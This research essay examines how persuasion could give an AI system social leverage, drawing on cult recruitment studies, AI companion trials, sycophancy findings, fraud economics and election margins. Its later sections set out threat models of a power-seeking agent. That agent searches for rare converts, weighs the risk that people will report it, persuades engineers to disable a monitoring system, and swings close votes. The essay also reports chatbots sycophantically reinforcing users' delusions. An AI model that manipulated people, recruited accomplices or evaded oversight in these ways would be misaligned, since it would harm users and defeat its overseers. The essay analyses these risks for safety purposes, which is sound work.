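Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the Unification Church. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), she explains that the church gave her a list of its British members and that she interviewed a random sample of them, usually for eight hours or more each. She lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members, workshop attendees and comparison groups of outsiders. Public research money funded the work.

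Throughout 1979, Barker tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential Unification Church workshop in the London area. The church controlled almost everything about these weekends. Barker writes in *In God's Name* that guests had little chance to talk among themselves without a member present, and that someone was likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's 1984 review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, adds that members showered guests with affection, left them no time to reflect and withheld important facts about the church.

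About 90% of the guests did not join. According to Sexton, 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Most of those who joined had left on their own, without anyone kidnapping them or arguing them out of it. An American psychologist who followed 104 potential recruits around the same time got very similar results. About 25 years later, Barker found that the great majority of the first members' children had also left, although the church had influenced them from birth.

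The workshop failed with 90% of its guests, so it was not irresistible. But the 4% who gave up jobs and studies to sell flowers in the street are a share 32 times as large as the 1 voter in 800 whom Kalla and Broockman estimate campaign contact persuades in general elections. The comparison favors the church, because its guests had volunteered for a religious weekend and some might have joined without the workshop. Still, the result fits the idea of a susceptible minority, a small share of people on whom a form of influence works far better than on the average person.

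Barker found no trait that would have reliably identified this minority in advance, so a group like the church has to try many people to find its converts. Those who joined were mostly middle-class and idealistic, and showed no sign of unusual suggestibility. When asked what their ideals had been before they met the church, they were especially likely to choose the answer "something", without knowing what.

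### The brainwashing dispute

After Jonestown, many people blamed such conversions on brainwashing. An American journalist had introduced the word in 1951 to describe how the Chinese Communists remade people's political beliefs. In the mid-1950s the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through this "thought reform". Interrogators had chained many of the Western prisoners and kept them awake, while cellmates denounced them until they confessed. Most confessed to crimes they had not committed, but only a few left prison as convinced Communists.

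The psychologist Edgar Schein studied American civilians imprisoned in China and American soldiers held during the Korean War. He divided the process of changing a prisoner's beliefs into three stages: breaking down his confidence in his old views, giving him new ones, and fixing the new ones in place. Lofland and Stark cite Schein's finding that even in a cell, the strongest influence came from a personal tie, the prisoner's identification with a cellmate who had already reformed.

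During the Korean War, captors controlled American prisoners' food, company and news for up to three years. Of the more than 4,000 who survived, 21 refused to go home, and some of them may have feared punishment for collaborating. Many more had cooperated in small ways without changing their beliefs. Coercion made prisoners do and say what their captors wanted far more often than it converted them.

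Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who often testified in court, extended the idea in *The process of brainwashing* to groups that do not lock anyone up. She argued that such groups control a member's time and contacts, create dependence, and reward new behaviour, all in steps too small for the member to notice. She considered violence unnecessary and even counterproductive.

Singer conceded that these programmes neither work on everyone nor change people permanently, and she objected to groups that cite the people who leave as proof of their innocence. She is right that a technique can be powerful without working on everyone, so Barker's figures refute only the strong form of the brainwashing theory, which holds that the techniques are irresistible. But Singer says only that "many" recruits succumb, and Barker's count is the best available measure of how many.

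The two sides also relied on different witnesses. Supporters of the brainwashing theory drew heavily on former members, especially those whose families had paid "deprogrammers" to hold them until they renounced the group. Barker reports that people who left voluntarily were considerably less critical. Richardson, in *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, argues that the theory suited parents, therapists and rival religious leaders, though that doesn't make it false. On the other side, Barker had defended attending conferences that the Unification Church paid for, and her opponents called her an apologist for cults.

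The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tried to defend the concept of brainwashing by arguing that it mainly works on people who have already joined, making it psychologically very hard for them to leave. Barker's figures do not rule this out for the few who stayed, but most of the people who joined left anyway.

In the 1980s an American Psychological Association (APA) task force chaired by Singer wrote a report on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* (Thomas, 1986) records that most members of the responsible board at first thought it a good report, but two outside reviewers then criticised it severely. One wrote that brainwashing was not a recognised theoretical concept and that psychologists did not know much about such techniques. The other said that there were no good data on the subject and that the report drew stronger conclusions than its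 evidence allowed.

In May 1987 the board rejected the report for lacking scientific rigour, but said in the same memo that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue (American Psychological Association, 1987). Opponents of the theory often cite the memo as the profession's final word against brainwashing, a reading that *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* disputes.

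### Coercive control

Controlling partners do in private some of what these groups do to their members. Evan Stark, another sociologist, gave the standard account in his 2007 book *Coercive Control*. He thought police and courts misunderstood domestic abuse by treating it as a series of separate assaults. In many cases the main harm is a continuing pattern in which one partner takes away the other's freedom. The abuser cuts her off from friends and family, monitors where she goes and whom she speaks to, takes control of money and transport so that she depends on him, and sets rules for ordinary things such as clothes, meals and housework. Violence, or the fear of it, often enforces the rules. Stark compared the result to being held hostage, and argued that men do this to women far more often than women do it to men.

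The share of people affected depends on the definition. In a large American government survey in 2010, about 41% of women and 43% of men reported some form of coercive control by a partner. The survey counted anyone who had experienced even one behavior on a list, such as a partner demanding to know where they were. Stark's view that men are the main perpetrators applies to the whole pattern he described, which far fewer people experience.

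Several countries have made coercive control a crime. In England and Wales, it has been an offence since 2015. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous, and must either make the victim fear violence on at least two occasions or cause serious distress that substantially affects their daily life. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Scotland and Ireland passed similar laws in 2018, and the Australian states of New South Wales and Queensland have followed. Police in England and Wales recorded about 44,000 such offences in the year to March 2023.

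These numbers do not mean that ordinary people are easily persuaded. Much of this is coercion. A woman may obey her partner because she is afraid, has no money of her own or could lose her children, even though she disagrees with him throughout. The partner also starts with the affection that a religious recruiter has to build up.

### What depends on physical control

A case that Barker followed for ten years shows how the elements combine. A well-educated woman in her early twenties, whom Barker calls Amy, answered an advertisement for yoga classes. She took more classes, then moved in with the group that ran them. It separated her from her family and discouraged close friendships between members, so she had nobody to check her doubts with. She fasted and slept little. At a remote training centre in South America, a trainer humiliated and sexually abused her. She later took part in an attempted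 hijacking that could have killed her and several others. She went to prison, and Barker says she is now an exemplary citizen.

Amy's story, the church's workshops and controlling relationships all involve a lot of time, isolation from other opinions, and affection or approval that the person comes to depend on. Each step also goes only a little further than the last. When the young woman signed up for yoga, she would have refused to hijack an aircraft. Researchers cannot ethically run experiments that add or remove these elements, so the separate effect of each element is unknown.

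Some of these methods work from a distance. Members of the Nichiren Shoshu movement lived at home and kept their jobs, and the group kept in close contact through phone calls at all hours and several meetings a week. Amy came to feel that her guru cared for her personally and spoke to her in dreams, although he almost certainly did not know she existed. A partner can monitor someone's messages and location from another city.

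Other elements need control of a person's surroundings. Someone at a distance can advise a person to drop her friends but cannot stop them from visiting her. Someone has to be physically present to keep people hungry or short of sleep, or to punish disobedience with violence. The evidence from Asia suggests that physical control mostly gets people to comply, while belief depends more on relationships. An agent that can only talk would therefore lack much of the power a captor has, but would keep more of the power a friend has.

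Building these relationships takes a lot of work, however, and most of it fails. By Barker's figures, the church had to host 25 guests for each one who was still a full-time member two years later. If one member looks after each guest for 15 hours a day over a two-day weekend, that comes to 750 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. The estimate leaves out the time spent on people who refused an invitation in the street and on new members after they joined. Barker once told a radio audience that the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain, and in 1984 Sexton put the number at about 500. Human recruiters have to spend these hours again on every newcomer, a limit that an AI companion talking to thousands of people at once would largely avoid.

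## Do long relationships with AI systems change what people believe?

Many people use the same AI system every day, and a long relationship could make it more persuasive. The system may remember what users have told it, earn their trust by being useful, agree with them so often that they stop doubting themselves, and take the place of friends who might have disagreed.

### How common these relationships are

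Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries for a study published in November 2026, according to Век. A third of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so more than three quarters of companion users must have had one too. Companion users were lonelier than others, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier.

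Other surveys give similar figures. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that more than a third of young people in 11 countries had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have significant emotional or social ties with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

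These figures include a lot of occasional use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. A third had, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had, 68% used a general assistant such as ChatGPT and only 5% used an app designed for companionship. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

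### What a month of conversation does

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran one of the first long trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The assigned mode and topic made only small differences.

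People who talked to ChatGPT longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might talk more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether it made anyone lonelier.

Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they made five versions, from cold and formal to warm and confiding. For four weeks, 2,028 participants each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

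| Outcome after repeated use | Warm versions compared with cold ones (points) |
|---|---|
| Sees the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Thinks that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feels understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Is sad when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believes that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Relies on the AI between conversations | +2.7 |

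The warm versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. They also became less appealing with time. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first conversation, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. But participants grew sadder about parting, and at the end 44% chose to say goodbye to the AI, although this took extra time.

About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. Most of these cases were not due to the model's warmth, since a warm version produced only one more case than a cold one for every 23 people. That rose to one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

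Half the models could use earlier conversations, and participants clearly noticed, but this memory had little effect on most outcomes. One reason may be that warm models seem to know the user anyway. Participants rated them 13 points more personalised than the cold ones even when neither had any memory. Experiments on tailored messages similarly found that facts about the listener added little.

The change in beliefs about consciousness is the trial's best evidence that a relationship can change what people think. The researchers did not instruct the models to argue that AI is conscious, although the warm versions did simulate emotions and claim personal experiences. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later, so repetition seems to have mattered. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. But the belief that AI is conscious matters politically,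 because people who hold it are more likely to be moved by an AI system that complains that it is oppressed, as in Grace's scenario.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with GPT-5. Many users protested online, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company gave paying subscribers access to the old model again. Users protested again when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and flattery, so some of the protesters may have missed the behaviour the company was trying to reduce.

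OpenAI reversed a product decision under pressure from GPT-4o's users, though nobody had instructed the model to recruit defenders. Developers train models partly on users' ratings of individual replies, and attachment can be a by-product of producing replies that people like. The reversal is a small example of social leverage arising without a plan.

The campaigns are weaker evidence of what attached users would do at a model's request. Some protesters simply preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it. All were asking for something they wanted for themselves, and keeping a favourite product requires little sacrifice. The protests also don't show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users cared.

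### Trust in an assistant that is wrong

Most persuasion experiments introduce participants to a stranger, but people consult the same AI assistant repeatedly. If they learn how reliable it is, long use should protect them from an unreliable one. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes per question.

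In the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the participant had answered. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, while others got no feedback. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth discussion.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
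|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure of, and right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was sure of, and right about | No | 38% | 48% |

When people got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them about as often as one that had been right (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). The researchers estimated that about 40% of people would have switched answers anyway on questions they were unsure about, but only about 3% on questions they were sure about. The adviser therefore talked many people out of correct answers even when they were sure.

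Trust mostly started high and fell when participants saw errors. In the fourth experiment, though, a good record helped GPT-5. It won the fifth discussion 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. A perfect record did not reliably help human advisers.

Participants with feedback could tell that the bad adviser was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as following instructions to mislead them. People dealing with an assistant with its own aims might therefore notice its errors without suspecting a motive.

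Each experiment lasted one session, and participants had no stake in the answers. In daily life, users quickly find out when an assistant's code fails to run, but they may never learn whether it was wrong about a friend's motives or a foreign war. Jones and colleagues did not test whether trust earned on subjects people can check carries over to subjects they cannot.

Other people can supply some of the missing feedback, if users still ask them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14. Those who stopped for 14 days met more people in person, spent more time socialising and became slightly less lonely, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they went back to AI. Many said they asked other people for help they would otherwise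 have got from the assistant. Most participants had used AI mainly for work and practical tasks, so an assistant can displace human advisers even when people don't use it as a companion. The study did not measure whether the extra socialising changed anyone's opinions.

### Sycophancy and delusions

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with success. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them rather than be accurate. It can distort beliefs even when the model isn't promoting a particular view, because users may treat the model's agreement as independent evidence.

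Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that a colleague is plotting against him, and he asks three friends whether they think so too. Each friend would say yes 80% of the time if his suspicion were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. If all three independently say yes, he should become 94% sure. Now suppose he asks a chatbot three times instead, and it says yes 95% of the time when such suspicions are right and 90% of the time when they are wrong. Three yeses should raise his confidence only to about 23%. If he gives them the same weight as his friends' answers, he ends up 94% sure on almost no evidence.

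Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the team used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The most common cause was sycophantic agreement, while outright fabrication was rarer. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user, and the user's story grew more elaborate with each confirmation.

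In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on one. Sharma and colleagues think the true share is higher, because many people never return to the chat to describe what they did. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so training on such ratings can make the problem worse. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, the share with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people sending feedback had changed.

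OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of serious mental distress. The last column converts these shares to numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, the figure that Sharma and colleagues cite for that period.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
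|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rates are tiny but the totals are large, and both are uncertain. When events are this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the estimate. If only 0.03% of users had signs of psychosis or mania, a system that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1 in every 2,500 other users would report 0.07%. OpenAI warns about false positives and says its estimates may change substantially.

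The rate and the total don't show how many cases chatbots cause. In any population of 800 million, some people will be having a psychotic episode in a given week, and some of them will be talking to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues found that users in the distorting conversations most often sought out the chatbot's agreement and built on it. Transcripts would look like this whether the chatbot made a delusion worse or the delusion was growing anyway. To find out which happened, researchers would have to compare similar people whose models differed in how sycophantic they were.

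Court cases leave the same question open. OpenAI was facing several lawsuits when it published its estimates, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Reveals Data on ChatGPT Users Showing Signs of Mental Health Crises*. In December 2025 the heirs of a Connecticut woman sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoid beliefs of her son, who killed her and then himself. A complaint gives one side's account, but a court can examine a single case in far more detail than a classifier can.

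If chatbots do contribute to some of these delusions, the cases would show that conversation can have an extreme effect on a few vulnerable people. But a sycophantic model goes along with the user's own ideas, so the cases would not show that a chatbot can lead those people to a conclusion it chose.

### Opinions built into writing tools

Experiments with writing assistants test whether an assistant can move people toward a chosen view. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggested text favoured one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their own opinions in a survey afterwards.

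Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, also found that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes. Their two experiments involved 2,582 people, most of whom did not notice the bias. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, and biased suggestions changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did (Digital Watch, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*).

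*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. When suggestions appear on the screen, writers stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and elaborate on the assistant's ideas. They end up with a text in their own name that argues for the assistant's position. An office worker may accept hundreds of such suggestions a week, though few will concern anything the persuader cares about.

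### Steering beliefs over months

The writing experiments measured opinions immediately after a single task, and the month-long trials were designed to measure attachment and well-being. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues tested whether long use of a covert chatbot could move users' views in a chosen direction, and it barely did. But the chatbot tried to persuade users only when the subject came up, and the experiment was not designed to make them attached to it.

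A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing evidence. Suppose one conversation moves an opinion by 13 points and 40% of that shift remains a month later, roughly as in the AI persuasion experiments. If the persuader returns every month and each conversation works as well as the first, the total shift eventually rises to about 22 points after each conversation and falls to about 9 before the next. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, the peak would exceed 60 points, enough to move most opponents to the other end of the scale.

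Such a large shift is unlikely, because listeners would have heard the arguments before. In Bartels's model of opinion, a repeated message adds little, and Kirk and colleagues' participants tired of the warm models within weeks. Attachment might make a large shift more likely if people give more weight to a friend's opinion than to a stranger's. A trial could measure both effects by giving people the same companion for six months and having it argue for one position with a random half of them. No such trial appears to have been published, and ethics boards would probably require the researchers to tell participants afterwards that the companion had been used to try to change their minds.

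## Are a few converts, or small shifts in many people, enough for power?

Most measured effects of persuasion are small on average or fade within months, and nobody has shown that a long relationship makes them much larger. An agent could still gain a lot of social leverage by looking for the rare people who are easy to persuade and ignoring everyone else, or by shifting a very large number of people slightly if an important outcome depends on a narrow margin.

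### What an average can hide

An average shift of 1 point on a 0–100 scale may mean that everyone moved by 1 point, or that 1 person in 100 moved from 0 to 100. The first would help an agent trying to win a close vote, and the second would help an agent looking for a single accomplice.

The best evidence that people respond much alike comes from *Persuasion in Parallel*, by the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021), which reports randomised experiments on many political issues. After reading the same information, people of different parties, ages, races and levels of education usually shifted their views in the same direction and by about the same amount, typically around 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. In one experiment, participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul calling for a flat income tax, then rated the idea from 1 to 7.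 The table shows how much the article raised their ratings.

| Participants | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 online workers | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| 518 policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. Coppock considers this a mild difference because the parties' starting positions were much further apart, and he accepts that no two groups respond identically. A factor of two is also small for an agent looking for accomplices, which would want people tens or hundreds of times easier to persuade than average.

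Comparisons between groups would miss such people if they were rare. Coppock and colleagues combined all the 2016 advertising experiments, and their estimate of the effect on voting intentions still had a typical chance error of 0.7 points. An advertisement that completely won over 1 voter in 1,000 would have raised the average by only 0.1 points. Each weekly sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people would have contained one or two of these voters, some of them in the control group.

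The few studies that follow individuals find more variation. In the conspiracy experiments, the most movable quarter of participants shifted a little over twice as far as the least movable quarter. In another study, 4% of the guests at the Unification Church's workshops were full-time members two years later. Susceptibility may also rise and fall with events such as moving house or failing an exam, so someone who refuses a persuader once might agree months later.

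### The arithmetic of searching

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 would do what an agent asks, and that the agent can't tell who. If it approaches *n* people and their responses are independent, the chance of finding at least one convert is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 99.3% for 5,000 people. An agent that needs only one convert could therefore very likely find one, even if its average effect looked negligible in a survey.

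The agent also has to worry about the other 999 people. Suppose 1 person in 100 reports the approach to someone who might act on it.

| People approached | Chance of at least one convert | Expected number of reports | Chance of no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 50 | Practically zero |

Each approach is ten times as likely to produce a report as a convert, so an agent that approaches enough people to be sure of a convert is also sure of being reported. Even if it approaches people one at a time, it gets a convert before the first report only about 1 time in 11.

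Better selection would greatly improve the agent's odds. If it could narrow its search to a group in which 1 person in 50 would agree, and the reporting rate stayed the same, it would find a convert before the first report two times in three. Making people less likely to report would also help. With 1 report per 1,000 approaches, the agent would have an even chance of finding a convert first without narrowing its search.

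In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that a failed attempt at persuasion can leak part of an AI system's plan. But they suggest that a system with its own goals could manage this risk by building trust before asking for anything, or by nudging someone who is already choosing between two options toward the one that suits it. The person would then have nothing odd to report.

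How much a report harms the agent depends on its situation. Fraudsters put up with millions of reports because many operate abroad, out of reach of the police. A company that believed a single report could switch off an AI system running on its own servers. But 50 people who each report one strange message to a different office may never trigger an investigation.

### Fraud

Criminals already search for rare, susceptible people on a huge scale. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from a little over $12 billion in 2024, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). That is about $47 for each of roughly 340 million residents, but the losses fall on far fewer people. A brochure from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts losses from investment fraud alone at $8.6 billion in 2025. IC3 received 72,984 complaints about such scams, according to Help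 Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), so the average complaint involved a loss of about $118,000.

The true total is much larger, because most victims don't report the fraud. The FTC cites a finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Allowing for this underreporting, it estimates that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024.

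Fraud is the best evidence that people can be talked into acting against their own interests, as long as they don't realise they are doing so. Some of the costliest scams begin with a fake security alert that seems to come from the victim's bank, according to the FTC (2026). Victims move their money to protect it, and often lose all the money they can access. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people can't be talked into acting against their own interests is more likely to hold for acts that people know will hurt them.

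The totals don't tell us how persuadable the average person is, since nobody counts the failed attempts. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012), a security researcher at Microsoft, offers a way to think about the failures. The paper starts with emails that promise a share of a West African fortune. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Many people recognise the story at once, so a competent liar would seem to have good reason to change it.

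Herley's explanation is that the first email costs almost nothing to send, but the correspondence that follows takes hours. Most people who reply to a plausible email would become suspicious before they paid, wasting the scammer's time. An absurd email puts these people off at the start, so the few who answer are unusually gullible. Herley guesses that perhaps 1 person in 10,000, or fewer, will end up sending money. He thinks a more believable message would attract more real victims but make less profit. He based this on a model and did not test rival emails, so scammers may write absurd emails for other reasons, such as copying one another.

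The model also gives a condition for when it pays to pursue everybody. If a successful scam yields a net gain G and a failed attempt costs C, pursuing everyone is profitable only when

share of people who would pay > C ÷ (G + C)

Suppose a victim is worth $2,000 to a scammer and a failed correspondence costs him $20 in wages. He breaks even when about 1 in 100 of the people he writes to pays. If an AI system handles the correspondence for 20 cents, he breaks even at 1 in 10,000 and has little reason to drive anyone away with an absurd story. Cheaper conversation can therefore increase the number of victims even if the AI is no more persuasive than the scammer was.

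Phishing is sending messages that appear to come from a trusted source, usually to get a password or a payment. According to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a 2024 study found AI-written phishing emails as effective as those written by communications professionals, and emails that drew on an organisation's internal information did particularly well. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, reports that AI can produce personalised messages 96% faster than people can. Writing equally effective emails much faster is a large gain for anyone searching for rare victims.

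Longer scams also depend on labour. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes trafficked or coerced workers in guarded compounds who each keep up dozens of these conversations. It also reports a controlled experiment in which participants chatted for seven days with either a human operator or an AI agent that passed for human. They trusted the AI significantly more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. Agreeing to a task in a week-long study is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings, but the result suggests that the slow, trust-building stage no longer needs a person.

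People who can be persuaded to do small things aren't rare. In controlled simulations, between about 9% and 20% of people fall for phishing messages, according to figures cited in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026). At the lower rate, messages to 25 employees would have a 91% chance of deceiving at least one, if the employees respond independently. The estimate of 1 in 1,000 is a better guess for requests that people would find strange or burdensome.

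### What a convert is worth

An agent seeking power cares far more than a fraudster does about who its converts are. The FBI's figures are slight evidence that a target's position matters. Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or a supplier to get a payment approved, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, more than three times as much as romance scams. These criminals target employees who control a company's money.

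People usually worry about AI persuading officials, executives and engineers for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues argue that in a government or company with a strict hierarchy, it is enough to influence the leaders, who then influence everyone below them. In their example, an AI system persuades a dictator to serve its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages, though this is partly trade. They also point out that a system confined to a closed computer can still act through the people who operate it. Operators talk to the system every day, so it can easily reach them. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this with his "AI-box" role-plays, in which one person pretends to be a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The role-plays are well known, but they were few and informal.

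Leaders have less freedom than this argument suggests. A chief executive who starts making strange decisions has to explain them to a board, and even a dictator needs subordinates to carry out his orders and rivals not to take advantage. It would be easier for an AI system to encourage a leader to do something he already half wanted to do.

Searching for a willing person also works much less well when the agent needs someone in an important position, because few people hold one. Suppose any of a company's 1,000 employees could leak a document that the agent wants published. If 1 in 1,000 would do it, the agent has a 63% chance of finding someone. Now suppose it wants to disable a monitoring system, and only five engineers can do that. At the same rate, the chance that at least one would agree is 0.5%. For an even chance, each engineer would need to be about 13% likely to agree, 130 times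 the original rate. The agent has no one else to approach, so the ceiling on how far it can move one person matters again.

Nobody has measured how easily people in such positions give way to an AI system. The flat-tax experiment provides limited evidence, because its policy professionals included congressional and other Washington staff, lawyers and journalists. The article changed their opinions about half as much as it changed those of online workers, and less than half of that effect remained ten days later. The estimates are rough, and the shift among Democratic professionals could be due to chance, but expertise seems to have reduced the effect of a single article without removing it. Changing an opinion about taxes is also very different from breaching a duty.

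### Moving many people slightly

An agent that can't find the right individual might instead try to shift millions of people slightly. American presidential elections are the obvious target, because a few states decide them and the margins there have been thin. The table uses the official results.

| Election | Close states that decided it | Winner's combined lead in those states | Voters who would have had to switch |
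|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | About 78,000 | About 39,000 |
| 2020 | Arizona, Georgia, Wisconsin | About 43,000 | About 21,500 |
| 2024 | Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | About 230,000 | About 115,000 |

More than 135 million people voted each time. (The switch in 2020 would have produced a tie in the Electoral College, which the House of Representatives would then have had to break.)

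Even these numbers are hard to reach with ordinary campaigning. Suppose a campaign had contacted everyone who voted in the three decisive states of 2020 and persuaded 1 in 800 to switch sides, which is Kalla and Broockman's rate. It would have won about 14,600 votes across the three states, enough to change the result in Georgia but not in Arizona or Wisconsin. At 1 in 300, it would have changed all three.

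A persuader less than three times as effective as ordinary campaigns could therefore have changed that election, but only if it reached everybody. If 1.7% of Wisconsin's voters had answered its messages, as in the midterm texting campaign that Tadepalli describes, nearly one in five of those who answered would have had to switch. The chatbots tested in the Harris–Trump race moved opposing voters by 4 points or less on a 100-point scale, so that rate looks out of reach for now.

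The persuader also doesn't know in advance where the margin will be narrow. Suppose a race is tied in the polls, and the final gap between the candidates typically differs from the polls by about 3 points. Persuading 0.5% of voters to switch sides moves the gap by 1 point, which raises the chance that the persuader's candidate wins from 50% to about 63%. That matters a lot to a campaign, but it is far from control over the result.

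Rivals reduce the gain further, because both sides can usually buy similar models and only the difference in how many people they persuade counts. If one side's AI wins over 1 voter in 300 and the other side's wins over 1 in 400, the first side's net gain is 1 voter in 1,200, less than a human campaign gets from contact that its opponent doesn't match.

This protection fails where nobody is arguing the other side, as with an obscure regulation or a minor local ballot measure. It could also fail if both campaigns rented the same model and the model preferred one side. The model would only need to help one campaign slightly more than the other, and it would still seem helpful to both.

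An agent that tipped an election would gain a politician it preferred, but no control over that politician. This could be enough for some goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI system might try to steer politics toward more data centres and less regulation of AI, and many candidates already favour both.

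## Do people and institutions adapt to persuasive AI?

A rival campaign is one check on a persuasive AI system. Listeners may be another if, as Grace suggested, they learn to see through it. Most of the experiments described so far gave people no warning and no time to learn, so their results may overstate how well the same systems would persuade a public that was used to them.

### Learning to recognise a tactic

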